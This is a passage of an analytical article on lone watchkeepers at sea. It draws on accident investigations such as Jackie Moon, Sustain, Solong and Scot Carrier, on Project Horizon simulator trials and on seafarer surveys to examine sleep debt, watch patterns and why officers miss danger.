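Officers must fall asleep on watch far more often than they run aground, since most of the sea has nothing to hit. These episodes are seldom recorded, but MSIU's *MV Kairit Final Safety Investigation Report* (2025), from Malta's marine accident investigators, describes one. The cargo ship left Mukran in Germany for Immingham on the evening of 12 October 2024, and the chief officer took over the watch at midnight. The next morning, he sent a seaman on a routine safety check and fell asleep in his seat. At 0650 the master came up to the bridge and found alarms ringing, the chief officer asleep and the ship 1.5 miles off course, heading for the Danish coast at Stevns Klint. The watch alarm was off. The master corrected the course and answered the incoming calls.

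Up to the moment the master walked in, this was almost exactly what had happened on Jambo. If he had found that the officer had just woken by himself, there might have been nothing to report. EMSA's *Annual Overview of Marine Casualties and Incidents 2025* (2025) notes that incidents ought to outnumber casualties, yet they made up only 15.5% of the 26,751 events that states reported from 2015 to 2024. This is probably because most near misses go unreported.

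Accident counts alone don't show how often officers fall asleep on watch. Suppose one lone night watch in 100,000 ends in a grounding because the officer fell asleep. Falling asleep could be an ordinary part of the job, happening on one watch in 100 and causing a grounding one time in 1,000. It could also be a rare and very dangerous lapse, happening on one watch in 10,000 and causing a grounding one time in ten.

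Accident counts also depend on how many accidents authorities investigate. European authorities launched 60 investigations in 2024, a third fewer than in 2023, and EMSA reports that the number has declined year by year since 2018. If the number of known fatigue groundings fell over the same period, fewer investigations could explain part of the fall.

### Nine out of twelve, but of how many ships?

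The fact that nine of the 12 officers worked six-on, six-off sounds like strong evidence against that pattern. Whether it is depends on how many ships use it. The following calculation is hypothetical. It imagines a fleet of 1,000 ships that had these 12 groundings, with three different guesses at how many of the ships worked six-on, six-off:

| Ships on six-on, six-off | Groundings per 1,000 such ships | Groundings per 1,000 other ships | Risk compared with other ships |
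|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 18 | 6 | three times as high |
| 750 | 12 | 12 | the same |
| 900 | 10 | 30 | a third as high |

The nine and the three are the same in every row, but the pattern goes from dangerous to apparently protective. The middle row is plausible for the ships that concern MAIB most, because MAIB described the heavy workload for two officers on Danio as typical of many coastal vessels in European waters.

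Even with a reliable figure for the fleet, accident rates would be hard to compare, because ships with two watchkeeping officers tend to be small, call at ports often and spend more of their time near land. They might run aground more than other ships even if their officers were well rested. A fair comparison would need ships on similar routes and would count night watches instead of ships.

In the Danio report, MAIB concluded that six-on, six-off watches "can no longer be considered safe", based partly on the run of groundings and partly on experiments with watchkeepers in simulators. The experiments and the reconstructions of individual officers' hours provide most of the support for this conclusion, because they bear on whether the pattern makes people sleepy. The figure of nine out of 12 adds little.

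The same objection applies to the finding that a third of night accidents involved a lone watchkeeper. If a third of ships sailed at night with one person on the bridge, we would expect that share even if lone watches were no more dangerous than others. Testing whether they are more dangerous would require knowing how many ships really sail this way, and ships' own records are unreliable. MAIB lists falsified logbooks, rest records and watch schedules among the features that its 20 cases shared.

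### Jackie Moon

Counting these accidents also requires deciding what caused each one. In the early hours of 1 September 2004, about a month after MAIB published its study, the 82-metre cargo ship Jackie Moon was heading up the Firth of Clyde to Glasgow. Her chief officer was both exhausted and drunk. MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Jackie Moon* (2005) explains how he came to be on watch.

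The previous morning, the chief officer had learned by telephone that his father had died in Ukraine. The master thought he was too upset to work, told him to rest and took the bridge himself until 0100. The chief officer did paperwork in the afternoon, drank about half a litre of brandy in the evening and slept from 2100 until 0050. When he came to the bridge, the master thought he was behaving normally and handed over the watch.

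For three hours, the lone watchkeeper on Jackie Moon did his job, speaking to the shore station by radio and changing course where the plan required it. He noticed that the ship was to the right of its track and, at about 0400, altered the autopilot from 011 to 006 degrees to bring it back. He then fell asleep in the bridge chair. The ship crossed the planned track and ran aground at Dunoon breakwater at 0430. He had no lookout, and neither he nor the master knew how to work the watch alarm.

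Good evidence supported both fatigue and alcohol as causes. The chief officer had slept five and a half hours in the previous 24. He had worked six hours on, six hours off for more than four months, and the ship had made nine port visits in August alone. A breath test at 1320, nearly nine hours after the grounding, still showed more than twice the legal limit. MAIB estimated from this that he had about 17 units of alcohol (170 millilitres of pure alcohol) in his blood when he took over the watch.

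MAIB thought alcohol alone was unlikely to have put him to sleep, since he had worked for three hours while his alcohol level was falling. It thought alcohol had more probably affected his judgement, so that he didn't call a lookout, and sat down even though he was tired and alone. It attributed his falling asleep to both fatigue and alcohol.

The Jackie Moon grounding can be classified under fatigue or alcohol. It belongs in any list of groundings in which fatigue played a part. It also met every condition for MAIB's 2013 count, except possibly the requirement that fatigue be the main cause. Adding or removing one such ship would change that count's total of 12 by 8%, but would hardly change the proportion on six-on, six-off watches. In the court records, Jackie Moon is a drink case, because the chief officer pleaded guilty to the alcohol charge and was fined £500. BBC Marmara, whose officer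 had been drinking before a midnight watch, is similarly hard to classify.

Fatigue and alcohol both contributed to Jackie Moon's accident. A table that allows one cause per accident has to omit one of them, and so understates how often that factor contributes. Recording every factor avoids this, but then the percentages add up to more than 100. They also don't show what share of accidents a particular remedy would prevent. For example, less brandy, more sleep, a lookout or a working alarm might each have kept Jackie Moon off the breakwater.

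Akhtar and Utne criticise the idea of a single root cause, because an analyst can always go back another step and the decision to stop is partly arbitrary. On Jackie Moon, the chief officer said he had not called a lookout because the seamen had spent the day unloading in Dundalk and would have to work cargo again in Glasgow. An analyst who starts from the missing lookout therefore soon has to consider the size of the crew. For most of August, the deck log would not have shown even that lookouts were missing. It listed a lookout for the month's sea passages before the last one, although the master admitted that the seamen rarely did the job, and all the entries seemed to be in the same handwriting.

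## Why do officers fall asleep on night watches?

The chief officer of the ship Danio fell asleep on watch despite having slept nearly nine hours in the previous 24. Sleepiness also depends on how much sleep a person has missed over the previous days or weeks, how long they have been awake, and the time of day. Whether a sleepy person falls asleep depends a good deal on their surroundings.

### Sleep pressure and the body clock

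The need for sleep, which researchers call sleep pressure, builds up while a person is awake and falls while they sleep. UK guidance for fishing crews, cited in MAIB's *Grounding and subsequent loss of the prawn trawler Sustain* (2025), recommends one hour of sleep for every two hours awake, or eight hours a day. People who regularly sleep less than this develop a sleep debt, which one good night may not clear.

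The body clock is an internal rhythm of about 24 hours that promotes wakefulness by day and sleep by night. During the day it offsets the growing sleep pressure, so most people are not much sleepier at six in the evening than at noon, but late at night it stops doing so. Alertness is lowest in the small hours and rises in the morning, even in someone who has been awake all night. An officer who starts a watch at midnight can therefore feel fine at one o'clock and be struggling to stay awake by four.

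The body clock still promotes wakefulness in the early evening, so it is hard to sleep before such a watch, as Jambo's chief officer found. A person who works every night and sleeps every day can partly shift the clock, but this takes days, and daytime work in port interrupts the adjustment.

Light, conversation, movement and urgent work can all mask sleepiness for a while, but there is little of any of these on a bridge at night. The officer keeps it dark to see out, the autopilot steers, and there is usually a comfortable chair. Giot, Lejeune and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey Exploring How Watch Officers Manage Effects of Sleep Restrictions*, asked 183 French officers when they felt sleepy on watch. They reported feeling sleepy about as often on monotonous passages as at night, and less often in traffic or narrow waters. An officer may therefore stay alert through a busy departure and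 become sleepy only once the ship is clear of traffic and the bridge goes quiet.

### A debt of 18 hours

The skipper of Sustain, a 17-metre prawn trawler from Ullapool in north-west Scotland, had built up a large sleep debt before the boat ran aground in November 2023. Like a lone watchkeeper on a cargo ship, the skipper was often alone in the wheelhouse with the autopilot on, while the two deckhands, the only other crew, worked or rested.

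On 15 November the skipper got up at about 0600, fished all day and landed the catch at 1900. The deckhands went home, but the skipper stayed until 0200 to mend a pump. The boat normally left at 0500 or later, but the skipper, who did not let the deckhands take it out of harbour, decided to sail at once and sleep on the way to the fishing grounds. The skipper slept for about four hours, from 0300 to 0710, and then worked through the day.

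At about 1930, on the way home in the dark, the skipper felt tired. He opened the wheelhouse windows, had a cup of coffee and sat down in the chair. The engine exhaust ran through the wheelhouse and kept it warm in all weathers. Wind or tide had pushed the boat about three degrees off course, and nobody corrected it. At 1946 the boat hit the rocks at the entrance to Loch Broom at 7.7 knots. Nobody was hurt, but the boat was a total loss.

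By then the skipper had slept for about four of the previous 36 hours. MAIB calculated that the skipper had built up a sleep debt of about 18 hours over the preceding weeks. The skipper had lost 7.8 hours of sleep over the four days of this fishing run, and had started it still 10.25 hours short from the run before. The crew usually took four or five days off between runs, but this time they had taken two.

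The figure of 18 hours is calculated by assuming that everyone needs the same amount of sleep and that each lost hour counts until the person sleeps an extra one. People's needs differ, and they make up part of a loss by sleeping more deeply. But the figure still explains why the skipper woke up tired that morning and thought nothing of it, since a fishing run normally felt like this by the fourth day.

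The body clock probably made the skipper's fatigue worse by hiding it. MAIB estimated that the skipper had the chance to sleep for up to seven hours that morning and afternoon, while the nets were out. The investigators thought the skipper kept working instead, partly because alertness rises towards midday and partly to let the deckhands rest.

The skipper had broken the daily rest limits but met the weekly minimum of 77 hours, because the two days ashore counted towards it. Hours off work count as rest under the rules, whether or not the person sleeps.

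### Asleep in daylight

Two months later, the master of the New Zealand cruise vessel Fiordland Navigator fell asleep on a midsummer evening with 57 passengers aboard. The ship made overnight trips in Doubtful Sound with a crew of nine, and only the master had to be qualified to navigate. At about 1804 on 24 January 2024, the master began a turn to port to leave a side arm of the fiord and fell asleep in the chair during the turn. The ship kept turning and ran into the shore three minutes later at 10.8 knots. Several people had minor injuries.

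*Maritime inquiry MO-2024-201, Passenger vessel, Fiordland Navigator, Grounding, Doubtful Sound* (2025), by New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission (TAIC), describes the hours of a master whose ship grounded the day before the end of a seven-day shift. The master worked from about 0600 to 2200 each day. The company's plan limited the working time to 14 hours by assuming the master would rest while the ship was alongside between trips, but the master spent much of that time on other duties, such as moving the ship off the berth to make room for another vessel. The master also gave up some of the shorter breaks at anchor to train the crew. On the day of the accident, the master had almost no rest.

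TAIC concluded that fatigue had very likely (a probability above 90%) impaired the master. The master was also taking a medicine that can cause drowsiness, but the investigators could not determine whether it had contributed.

The evidence for a sleep debt is weaker here than on Sustain. A master who went to bed at 2200 and got up at 0545 could have slept for nearly eight hours, about the recommended amount. TAIC pointed out that weather and ship movements may wake a master who has sole responsibility for the vessel, but nobody had recorded how well this master slept. The operator, RealNZ, recorded rest hours for its land transport staff, as regulations required, but had only recommended hours for its seafarers. It has since tightened its monitoring of working hours, according to TAIC's *Fatigue led to cruise vessel impacting Doubtful Sound mountainside*.

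The effect of a long working day is better established and may matter as much. *Fatigue in the shipping industry* (Houtman, Miedema and colleagues, 2005) cites research in which the risk of an accident at work doubled after the twelfth hour and tripled after the fourteenth. Fiordland Navigator's master had been working for about 12 hours.

### What six hours off leaves for sleep

On a ship with two watchkeepers, officers can build up a sleep debt simply by following the schedule. For example, an officer working six-on, six-off might have the watches from midnight to 0600 and from noon to 1800. Each break lasts six hours, but the officer spends some of that time on things other than sleep.

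Project Horizon, a European study of watchkeepers in ship simulators, measured how long officers on this pattern took to get to bed after a watch. Its *Final Report Summary*, on the EU research portal CORDIS, gives about 50 minutes after a night watch and closer to 100 minutes after a late afternoon or evening one. The summary also describes this as the time taken to get to sleep. Either way, it probably includes washing and a snack after the watch, so the table below does not deduct those again. The table also assumes 40 minutes for getting up, washing, eating and reaching the bridge, and two hours of port work. The port work all falls in the evening break because the other break has to be uninterrupted.

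| | 0600 to noon | 1800 to midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Length of break | 6 h | 6 h |
| From end of watch to bed | 50 min | 1 h 40 min |
| Getting up, washing, eating, reaching the bridge | 40 min | 40 min |
| Left for sleep on a day at sea | 4 h 30 min | 3 h 40 min |
| Left for sleep with two hours of port work | 4 h 30 min | 1 h 40 min |

On a quiet day at sea, this comes to just over eight hours of sleep in two periods, which would be enough judging by the total alone. With two hours of port work, the total falls to about six hours.

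But people do not sleep for all the time available. In Horizon's Swedish trials, officers working six hours on, six hours off slept for an average of 162 minutes per break, or five hours and 24 minutes a day. The body clock accounts for much of the difference. The officer in the table would go to bed at 1940, less than two hours after the period from 1400 to 1800 when Horizon's participants were most alert.

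Two officers could also divide the day unequally. Houtman and colleagues suggested four hours on, eight off, eight on and four off, which gives each officer one long break without adding anyone to the crew. By the same arithmetic, an eight-hour break after a night watch would leave time for six and a half hours of unbroken sleep. But each officer would also have to stand an eight-hour watch, and Horizon found that sleepiness increased as a watch went on.

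### Project Horizon

Project Horizon ran from 2009 to January 2012 and is still the most thorough experiment on watch patterns. Ninety officers lived on ships' hours for a week at a time and kept watch in simulators. Their simulated voyages included port calls, cargo work, traffic and stretches that the project's *Fatigue at Sea* (2011) calls "distinctly boring". At Chalmers University in Sweden, 30 deck officers worked four hours on and eight off, and 20 worked six on and six off. At Warsash Maritime Academy in England, 20 deck officers and 20 engineer officers all worked six on and six off.

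The officers rated their sleepiness every hour on a scale from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). Before and after each watch, they took a five-minute test in which they pressed a button whenever a target appeared. They kept diaries and wore wrist recorders, and twice during the week the researchers attached electrodes to their heads to record brain activity. At the end of each bridge watch, the staff secretly reset the voyage so the next officer sailed the same stretch of sea under the same conditions at a different time of day.

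The Chalmers trials also tested what happens when an officer loses a rest period. Once during the week each participant had to do cargo work and paperwork through a break instead of sleeping. The researchers compared the next watch with the corresponding one in the other half of the week:

| Chalmers trials | Four on, eight off | Six-on, six-off |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep per break | 211 min | 162 min |
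| Average sleepiness, all watches | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Sleepiness on the comparison watch | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Sleepiness after a lost break | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| Reaction time on the comparison watch | 283 ms | 289 ms |
| Reaction time after a lost break | 306 ms | 339 ms |

Officers working six hours on, six hours off slept about an hour and a half less per day than those on the other pattern and felt sleepier on every watch. But average sleepiness differed by only 0.7 points, both averages were on the alert side of the scale's midpoint, and the six-on, six-off officers' reaction times were no worse. Losing a single break raised sleepiness by more than two points on either pattern, about three times the difference between the patterns.

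This suggests that port work is a greater danger than the watch pattern by itself. Their effects are hard to separate, because ships with two watchkeepers tend to call at ports often and their officers have fewer free hours for the extra work.

The electrode recordings showed how easily officers fall asleep on watch. The researchers counted officers as having fallen asleep if they had at least one 20-second spell of light sleep. Between midnight and 0400, four out of ten officers on the four-hour pattern fell asleep, and slightly more of those on six-on, six-off. In both six-on, six-off teams, at least half the officers slept on the bridge during the recordings.

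CORDIS's summary concludes that six-on, six-off is "generally more likely to produce sleep occurrences". The results point that way, but the difference was not statistically significant. The Warsash deck officers, who worked the same six-hour watches, slept much less on the bridge. At most two fell asleep on any watch, and that was between 1800 and midnight. The Warsash officers did not lose a break, which may explain some of this, but in groups of about ten, two or three people dozing off can change the result.

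If four officers in ten doze at least briefly on a midnight watch, even with electrodes on their heads and instructors watching, short sleeps must be common at sea, and nearly all of them must end harmlessly. Accident counts alone could not show how common they are. We cannot tell from the trials how often a 20-second doze turns into a three-hour sleep like the one on Danio.

### How much like a ship was it?

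*Fatigue and Performance in Bridge and Engine Control Room Watchkeeping* (Maurier, Corrignan and colleagues, 2011) describes simulator conditions at Warsash that were in several ways easier than those on a ship. The weather was always mild, and there were no tides to work out. The participants slept in a building a few minutes' walk away, where no engine noise, vibration or rolling disturbed them and nobody interrupted their rest. The researchers had also chosen healthy people without sleep disorders, limited them to four cups of coffee a day and banned alcohol. Real crews include people who snore, worry or drink, and many crew members stay aboard for months.

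Other features of the study could have made the participants either sleepier or more alert than they would be at sea. They knew that they could not sink anything, and instructors would step in to prevent a collision, which may have made it easier to doze off. Having electrodes fitted, which took up to 40 minutes of a watch, and being observed by staff throughout may have kept them more alert. The officer was physically alone on the bridge, much like a lone watchkeeper, but could radio the lookout, who was an instructor, for help.

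At Warsash, the deck officers' average sleepiness rose from 3.1 on the first day to 4.3 on the fifth and sixth. The week-long Horizon test was also too short to show whether sleepiness would have kept rising, levelled off or fallen as people got used to the routine.

Recordings from real ships provide a partial check on the simulator's figures. *Sleep Architecture and Sleep-Related Breathing Disorders of Seafarers on Board Merchant Ships* (Kerkamm, Dengler and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier measurements in which watchkeepers slept 5.5 hours a day and crew who worked only by day slept 5.8. Another comparison found 4.7 hours for navigating officers. The simulator's figure of 5.4 hours for six on, six off is close to these. Its figure for four on, eight off was seven hours, more than even the day workers slept at sea.

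If most of the ships in those studies used the four-hour pattern, as larger ships usually do, then the simulator trials underestimated how tired it leaves officers at sea. Something about life aboard, such as noise, motion or extra duties, would be taking away much of the sleep that a longer break allows. The difference between the two patterns would be smaller at sea than in the trials.

### What surveys and shipboard studies add

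A research programme at Cardiff University covered far more people than Horizon but relied mostly on self-reports. Smith, Allen and Wadsworth surveyed 1,856 seafarers for *Seafarer Fatigue* (2006), and one in four watchkeepers said they had fallen asleep on watch. In the French survey of 2022, the figure was 29%. A Swedish survey of 2008 and 2010, which Project Horizon cites, found that about 70% of officers had nodded off on watch at least once in their careers. The Swedish question was about nodding off, which many people would not call falling asleep, so the three results may be closer than they look.

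Smith and colleagues also asked 203 seafarers to keep diaries during a tour of duty, and most continued them through their leave. Fatigue rose most in the first week aboard, so Horizon's seven days probably covered the steepest increase. The seafarers typically did not recover until the second week of leave, which fits what happened on Sustain, where two days ashore were not enough to recover.

The Cardiff team found that poor sleep, noise, stress, long hours and frequent port calls all contributed to fatigue, and that people exposed to most of these at once were the most fatigued. Crew on a small bulk carrier did worse than those on other ships in both their own ratings and performance tests. Ships of that type combine short port stays with long periods under pilotage, and many have only two watchkeepers. The respondents came largely from what the researchers called the "better end" of the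 industry, so the survey may understate the problem.

Recent studies aboard ships have used better instruments but very few participants. Kerkamm and colleagues made what they believe are the first sleep-laboratory recordings on working merchant ships. They recorded one sleep for each of 19 men on two container ships and a bulk carrier. The 11 watchkeepers slept less and woke more often than the eight day workers, but did not rate themselves as any sleepier. If this holds more widely, officers are poor judges of how tired they are.

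Fourteen of the 19 men also had at least mild sleep apnoea, in which the airway repeatedly closes during sleep and half-wakes the sleeper. The proportion is probably much lower among seafarers in general, because the researchers had sought out known snorers. Apnoea can leave someone tired even after a full night in bed. Only three of the 14 reported excessive daytime sleepiness.

Researchers have found short sleep in nearly every group of seafarers they have measured. Youn and Lee (2020), in *Seafarers' Physical Activity and Sleep Patterns*, put wrist recorders on 51 maritime students and found short sleep both in port and at sea, and on both day and night duty. More than 67% of the navigating officers in *Stress and Strain among Seafarers Related to the Occupational Groups* reported a sleep deficit.

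However, the methods are weak. In *Measurement Methods of Fatigue, Sleepiness, and Sleep Behaviour Aboard Ships*, Kerkamm, Dengler and colleagues (2021) reviewed 21 studies, none of which rated above ordinary observational research on a standard scale of evidence. They warn that people tend to overestimate their sleep in diaries. Wrist recorders, which detect sleep from lack of movement, can fail when the ship is moving; one team had to discard 6% of its recordings.

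Researchers disagree most about the watch pattern. Houtman and colleagues, writing for the Dutch transport ministry, found the evidence linking six-on, six-off to fatigue "inconclusive". They cited a 1999 comparison of three watch systems in which none came out best, and a 1997 Dutch study in which crews found the two-watch system less taxing because it was simple and regular. That was a fair reading in 2005, but Horizon has since shown that officers on six-on, six-off sleep less and feel sleepier, at least in a simulator. Regularity is an advantage, but crews lose it when port work interrupts the pattern.

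The French survey found only a modest difference between the two main patterns. About 44% of officers on six-on, six-off said they could get enough sleep aboard, against 51% on four-on, eight-off. Among officers on 12-on, 12-off, 78% said they could. They work as many hours a day as officers on six-on, six-off, but get their time off in one block. Houtman and colleagues also thought this pattern looked best for avoiding fatigue. So splitting officers' rest in two, as six-on, six-off does, may do as much harm as the long hours.

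*Factors affecting seafarers' fatigue* (Ma and Liao, 2025), a review of 18 studies, includes one that seems to contradict all this. It found that fatigue increased with the number of port calls but that night duty had no effect. This may be because "fatigue" in such questionnaires usually means general exhaustion. A person who is no more exhausted than their colleagues can still be unable to stay awake at four in the morning.

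### How officers try to stay awake

The French survey also asked officers what they do about sleepiness on watch and how well it works. The last column here is an addition, and considers which methods a lone watchkeeper could use:

| Method | Use it often or very often | Consider it effective | Open to a lone watchkeeper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee or other caffeine | 56% | 72% | Yes |
| Talking to colleagues | 54% | 91% | Hardly |
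| Music | 27% | 67% | Yes, though it can drown out other sounds |
| Moving about or stretching | 20% | 81% | Yes |
| A rest break | under 10% | 67% | No |
| A nap during the watch | under 10% | 58% | No |

An officer alone on watch can't talk to a colleague, which is the method of staying awake that officers trust most. Nobody has properly tested whether conversation works, and the officers' ratings are only opinions, but a colleague is also likely to notice when the officer stops answering. A lone officer can't nap either, though researchers have shown that napping, along with caffeine, restores alertness in drivers.

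Officers in several of these accidents had tried to stay awake with caffeine, movement and fresh air. Jambo's chief officer walked about the bridge and sent for coffee. Sustain's skipper opened the windows and had coffee, as official guidance advised, but then sat down, which the same guidance warned against. Caffeine takes around half an hour to have much effect, and Sustain was on the rocks in about a quarter of an hour. The Nautical Institute's *Fishing for a living is tiring* concludes that someone who needs coffee and fresh air to stay awake needs rest.

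Sleeping before a watch is the better remedy, and 80% of the French officers said they napped beforehand to prevent sleepiness. On a six-on, six-off schedule, this often means trying to sleep in the early evening, which is difficult, as already described.

An officer who is too tired can also ask somebody else to take over, but few do. More than three quarters of the French officers never asked for a replacement when they felt sleepy on the bridge, and only 9% had ever asked to be excused from a watch because of severe fatigue. Over a third said they at least occasionally carried on when they felt too tired to.

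Under Sustain's risk assessment, a tired watchkeeper was supposed to call another crew member. MAIB considered this ineffective because it relies on tired people to judge how tired they are. The two deckhands were awake and sorting the catch when the skipper fell asleep, and calling one of them up would have delayed the landing and lengthened an already long day. The choice is even harder on a ship with two watchkeepers, because the only qualified relief is the other officer, who is probably asleep and will be short of sleep on his next watch if woken.

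## Why do lone officers who are awake miss danger?

Some lone watchkeepers are awake when their ship hits something. In December 2021 the second officer of the cargo ship Scot Carrier was talking to a stranger on a tablet when his ship ran into a barge, and two men died. The master of the container ship Solong, which hit an anchored tanker in March 2025, had two crew members with him on the bridge for part of the last hour. Both accidents led to criminal trials and MAIB investigations. Courts and investigators have explained such failures quite differently.

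### Solong

Solong worked a fixed North Sea route between Rotterdam, Grangemouth and Hull (MAIB interim report, 2025). On 10 March 2025 it was sailing from Grangemouth to Rotterdam. At 0130 it passed the Longstone lighthouse in the Farne Islands, where Danio had grounded, and turned to a heading of about 150 degrees (gCaptain, *UK's MAIB Leads Multi-National Investigation into North Sea Ship Collision*). It was on the same heading at 0947, when it hit the tanker Stena Immaculate at about 16 knots. The tanker was anchored off the Humber with 220,000 barrels of jet fuel. The collision caused an explosion and a fire that spread to both ships. Mark Pernia, a 38-year-old seaman at Solong's bow, died, and searchers never found his body.

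Vladimir Motin, the master of Solong, had been alone on watch since 0700, and neither ship had a dedicated lookout, according to Riviera's report on MAIB's interim findings. Both ships carried more people than their certificates required, according to The Maritime Executive's *UK Reports Says Neither Ship Had Lookouts Despite Patchy Visibility*. Motin was 59, had been at sea for 40 years and had commanded Solong for 15.

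On 2 February 2026 a London jury convicted Motin of gross negligence manslaughter. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *North Sea boat crash captain convicted over ‘exceptionally bad’ negligence* (2026), the prosecution argued that Solong's instruments had shown the tanker dead ahead for more than 30 minutes and that Motin could have seen it by eye for the last 12. The equipment had no faults, and the ship changed neither course nor speed. The prosecutors described the visibility as clear, whereas MAIB had called it patchy. At 16 knots a ship covers just over three miles in 12 minutes, so even if Motin could not see much further than that, he had ample time to turn.

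The verdict did not settle why he did nothing. He might never have noticed the tanker, or he might have noticed it and failed to avoid it, and either could amount to gross negligence. The trial judge, Baker (2026), in *R v Vladimir Motin*, decided the point himself in a separate ruling before he passed sentence. Motin's defence was that he had kept a proper lookout throughout and then made mistakes. Baker went through his account step by step:

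| Before impact | Motin's account | Baker's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes, 8 miles | He identified the risk of collision. | A ship that hits an anchored tanker head-on at full speed has most likely not noticed it. |
| 12 minutes, 3 miles | He was watching the tanker by eye and decided to turn at one mile. | He would have seen that it was at anchor, and was unlikely to have waited. |
| About 4 minutes, 1 mile | He tried to switch from autopilot to manual steering, and the ship did not respond. | The top button is autopilot and the bottom one manual. He would not have pressed the wrong one. |
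| Shortly afterwards | He took a robot's head on the autopilot button for a smiley face, and thought manual steering was on. | A colleague had explained the stickers to him in April 2024, and he had sailed with them for months. |
| Under 2 minutes, half a mile | He believed he had no steering, kept going at full speed and sounded no alarm. | He believed he had room for an emergency stop, and would have ordered one. |

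Motin's behaviour after the impact also counted against him. For a full minute he did nothing except pull back the throttle when he heard the engine overload. Baker thought this fitted a man taken by surprise better than one who had been bracing himself. After the crew abandoned ship, Motin gave the chief engineer the impression that he had noticed the tanker only at the last moment, and he told none of the crew about a steering failure.

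The WhatsApp messages from Motin's wife are harder to interpret. According to the prosecutors, she told him to think of an alibi and advised him to say he had not seen the other ship on his instruments, which sounds like an invented excuse. Baker thought she had probably got the idea from Motin, who had told her what really happened. Neither reading is certain, but Baker did not treat any single piece of evidence as proof.

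Baker concluded that Motin had "more likely" kept no proper lookout from about 1000 by the ship's clocks, which ran an hour ahead of UK time, until the collision at 1047. On this view, Motin stopped keeping a proper lookout about ten minutes before the radar first picked up the tanker, at about 1010, and then missed it for 37 minutes. Baker would have given him a longer sentence for seeing the tanker ahead and carrying on at full speed without warning anyone, which he considered worse.

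Baker did not say what Motin had been doing instead of looking out. An independent expert, an experienced master, thought Motin must either have ignored a collision he knew was coming or have been too distracted to notice. The chief engineer and the cook spent 20 to 30 minutes on the bridge during the period when Motin was probably not looking out, so he was presumably awake for at least that part. He could have dozed off after they left, but Baker never mentioned sleep.

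The visit may be part of the explanation. Company makes a watch less dull, but it also distracts the officer, and neither visitor was assigned as a lookout. If they arrived at about 1000, they had left by 1030, a few minutes before anyone could have seen the tanker by eye.

On 5 February Baker sentenced Motin to six years in prison, of which he must serve four before he can be released on licence. In his sentencing remarks, Baker (2026) accepted that Motin had a good record but said he had fallen prey to "a complacency and arrogance". As an example, he said that Motin routinely sailed with the watch alarm off, knowing that this broke the international convention on safety at sea. Baker did not find that the alarm would have prevented the collision, because he thought that would be speculation. If Motin was awake, the alarm might well have made no difference, because it checks only that somebody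 on the bridge is active.

MAIB may be able to say more about those 47 minutes in its final report, which does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. It announced its interim findings in *Solong and Stena Immaculate interim report published* (2025).

### Scot Carrier

Much more is known about the watch on Scot Carrier, because the voyage data recorder stored audio from the bridge and images from its screens. MAIB's report on the Scot Carrier collision (2023) follows the second officer almost minute by minute.

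The 90-metre ship was three years old and was carrying timber from Latvia to Scotland with a crew of eight, two more than its certificate required. Early in the evening of 12 December 2021, the master smelled alcohol on the chief officer's breath, sent him to rest and took over his watch. The second officer, who was due to relieve the master later, went to his cabin, watched a film, drank several beers and slept from about 2000. He came up to the bridge at 2214 and talked to the master for an hour before taking over. The master noticed nothing unusual.

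At first the second officer did his job, altering course slightly eight minutes into the watch to give more room to a ship he was overtaking. He also listened to music and watched a video now and then. At 0154 he sat down in the bridge chair and opened a video chat site that connected him with strangers.

Four minutes later Scot Carrier entered a traffic separation scheme between Sweden and the Danish island of Bornholm. Karin Høj, a 55-metre dredging barge with two men aboard, was 7.7 miles ahead in the same lane, moving at about half Scot Carrier's speed. The second officer turned on the bridge lights to show one chat user his surroundings, and soon afterwards turned on the searchlight to show the cargo on deck.

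At 0303 Scot Carrier's transponder equipment classed the barge Karin Høj, 2.2 miles ahead, as a dangerous target. If neither vessel had altered course, they would have passed almost a mile apart. But Scot Carrier's planned route turned to starboard, towards the barge. At 0319 the second officer zoomed out on the electronic chart to show a chat user where he was. Two minutes later he told the user that he had to alter course, and changed the autopilot from 220 to 270 degrees without first checking for traffic. Karin Høj was 0.8 miles away on the side to which he was turning.

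Scot Carrier's officer was already talking to somebody else when he saw a light close to the starboard bow and shouted "Wait, wait, wait!" The barge, Karin Høj, was about 225 metres away, and Scot Carrier needed 600 metres to stop. The ships collided 50 seconds later, at 0327. Karin Høj capsized, possibly in less than 20 seconds. Divers later found its master dead inside. They did not find the mate, who had presumably been alone on its bridge.

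The second officer put the engine back to full ahead and eventually resumed his course. He called the master nearly 17 minutes after the collision, when the Swedish rescue centre was already asking about his manoeuvres. MAIB attributed this to shock and denial, possibly influenced by drink. It thought the delay had probably not caused any deaths, because anyone without protection in the 4°C water would have survived for only a few minutes.

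The mate of the barge Karin Høj could have been fully alert and still had little chance of avoiding the collision. Scot Carrier had been overtaking for more than an hour, and he would have expected it to keep clear. After it turned, he had barely three minutes to notice and react. Tinted film, which the crew had stuck on the rear windows to stop reflections on the screens, would have dimmed the lights of a ship coming up from behind. Investigators found the key of the barge's watch alarm in the "on" position. Danish rules required a seaman as well as the two officers, but the barge had sailed without one, so it had nobody to act as lookout.

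The second officer of Scot Carrier had been drinking, so his case is an imperfect example of an officer losing interest in his watch. His blood alcohol was 0.042% five and a half hours after the collision, so he had been well over the UK limit of 0.05% during the watch. The company considered him conscientious, he rarely bought alcohol aboard, and MAIB found no evidence of such serious distraction on his other watches. It concluded that alcohol had probably influenced his decision to chat almost continuously.

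But MAIB treated the drinking as only the last in a series of failures. The crew never posted lookouts at night, although the logbook listed one for every hour of darkness. The watch alarm was off, and the officers had also disabled the alarms that warn of other ships and dangers ahead. Neither the company's audits nor those by Lloyd's Register had found any of this.

Courts in two countries convicted two officers and the ship's operator:

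| Defendant | Offence | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Second officer | Manslaughter and maritime drunkenness (Denmark, June 2022) | 18 months in prison |
| Sam Farrow, master | Failing to operate the ship in accordance with its safety management system (England, February 2025) | 8 months, suspended for 12 months, and £25,000 costs |
| Intrada Ships Management, operator | Failing to operate the ship safely (England, February 2025) | £180,000 fine and £500,000 costs |

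The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Ship's master and operator sentenced over fatal crash at sea* (2025) describes the English cases. The agency argued that Intrada already knew officers were keeping watch alone on some of its ships and had failed to stop it. Intrada fought the case and lost after a four-week trial. Farrow, who had been promoted to master three weeks before the collision, pleaded guilty. The case against him was that he knew his second officer was not doing his duties as officer of the watch. This seems to conflict with MAIB's favourable picture of the second officer. Both could be right if Farrow knew about the missing lookout and the disabled alarms, which were normal on the ship, but not about the tablet.

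### Little to do

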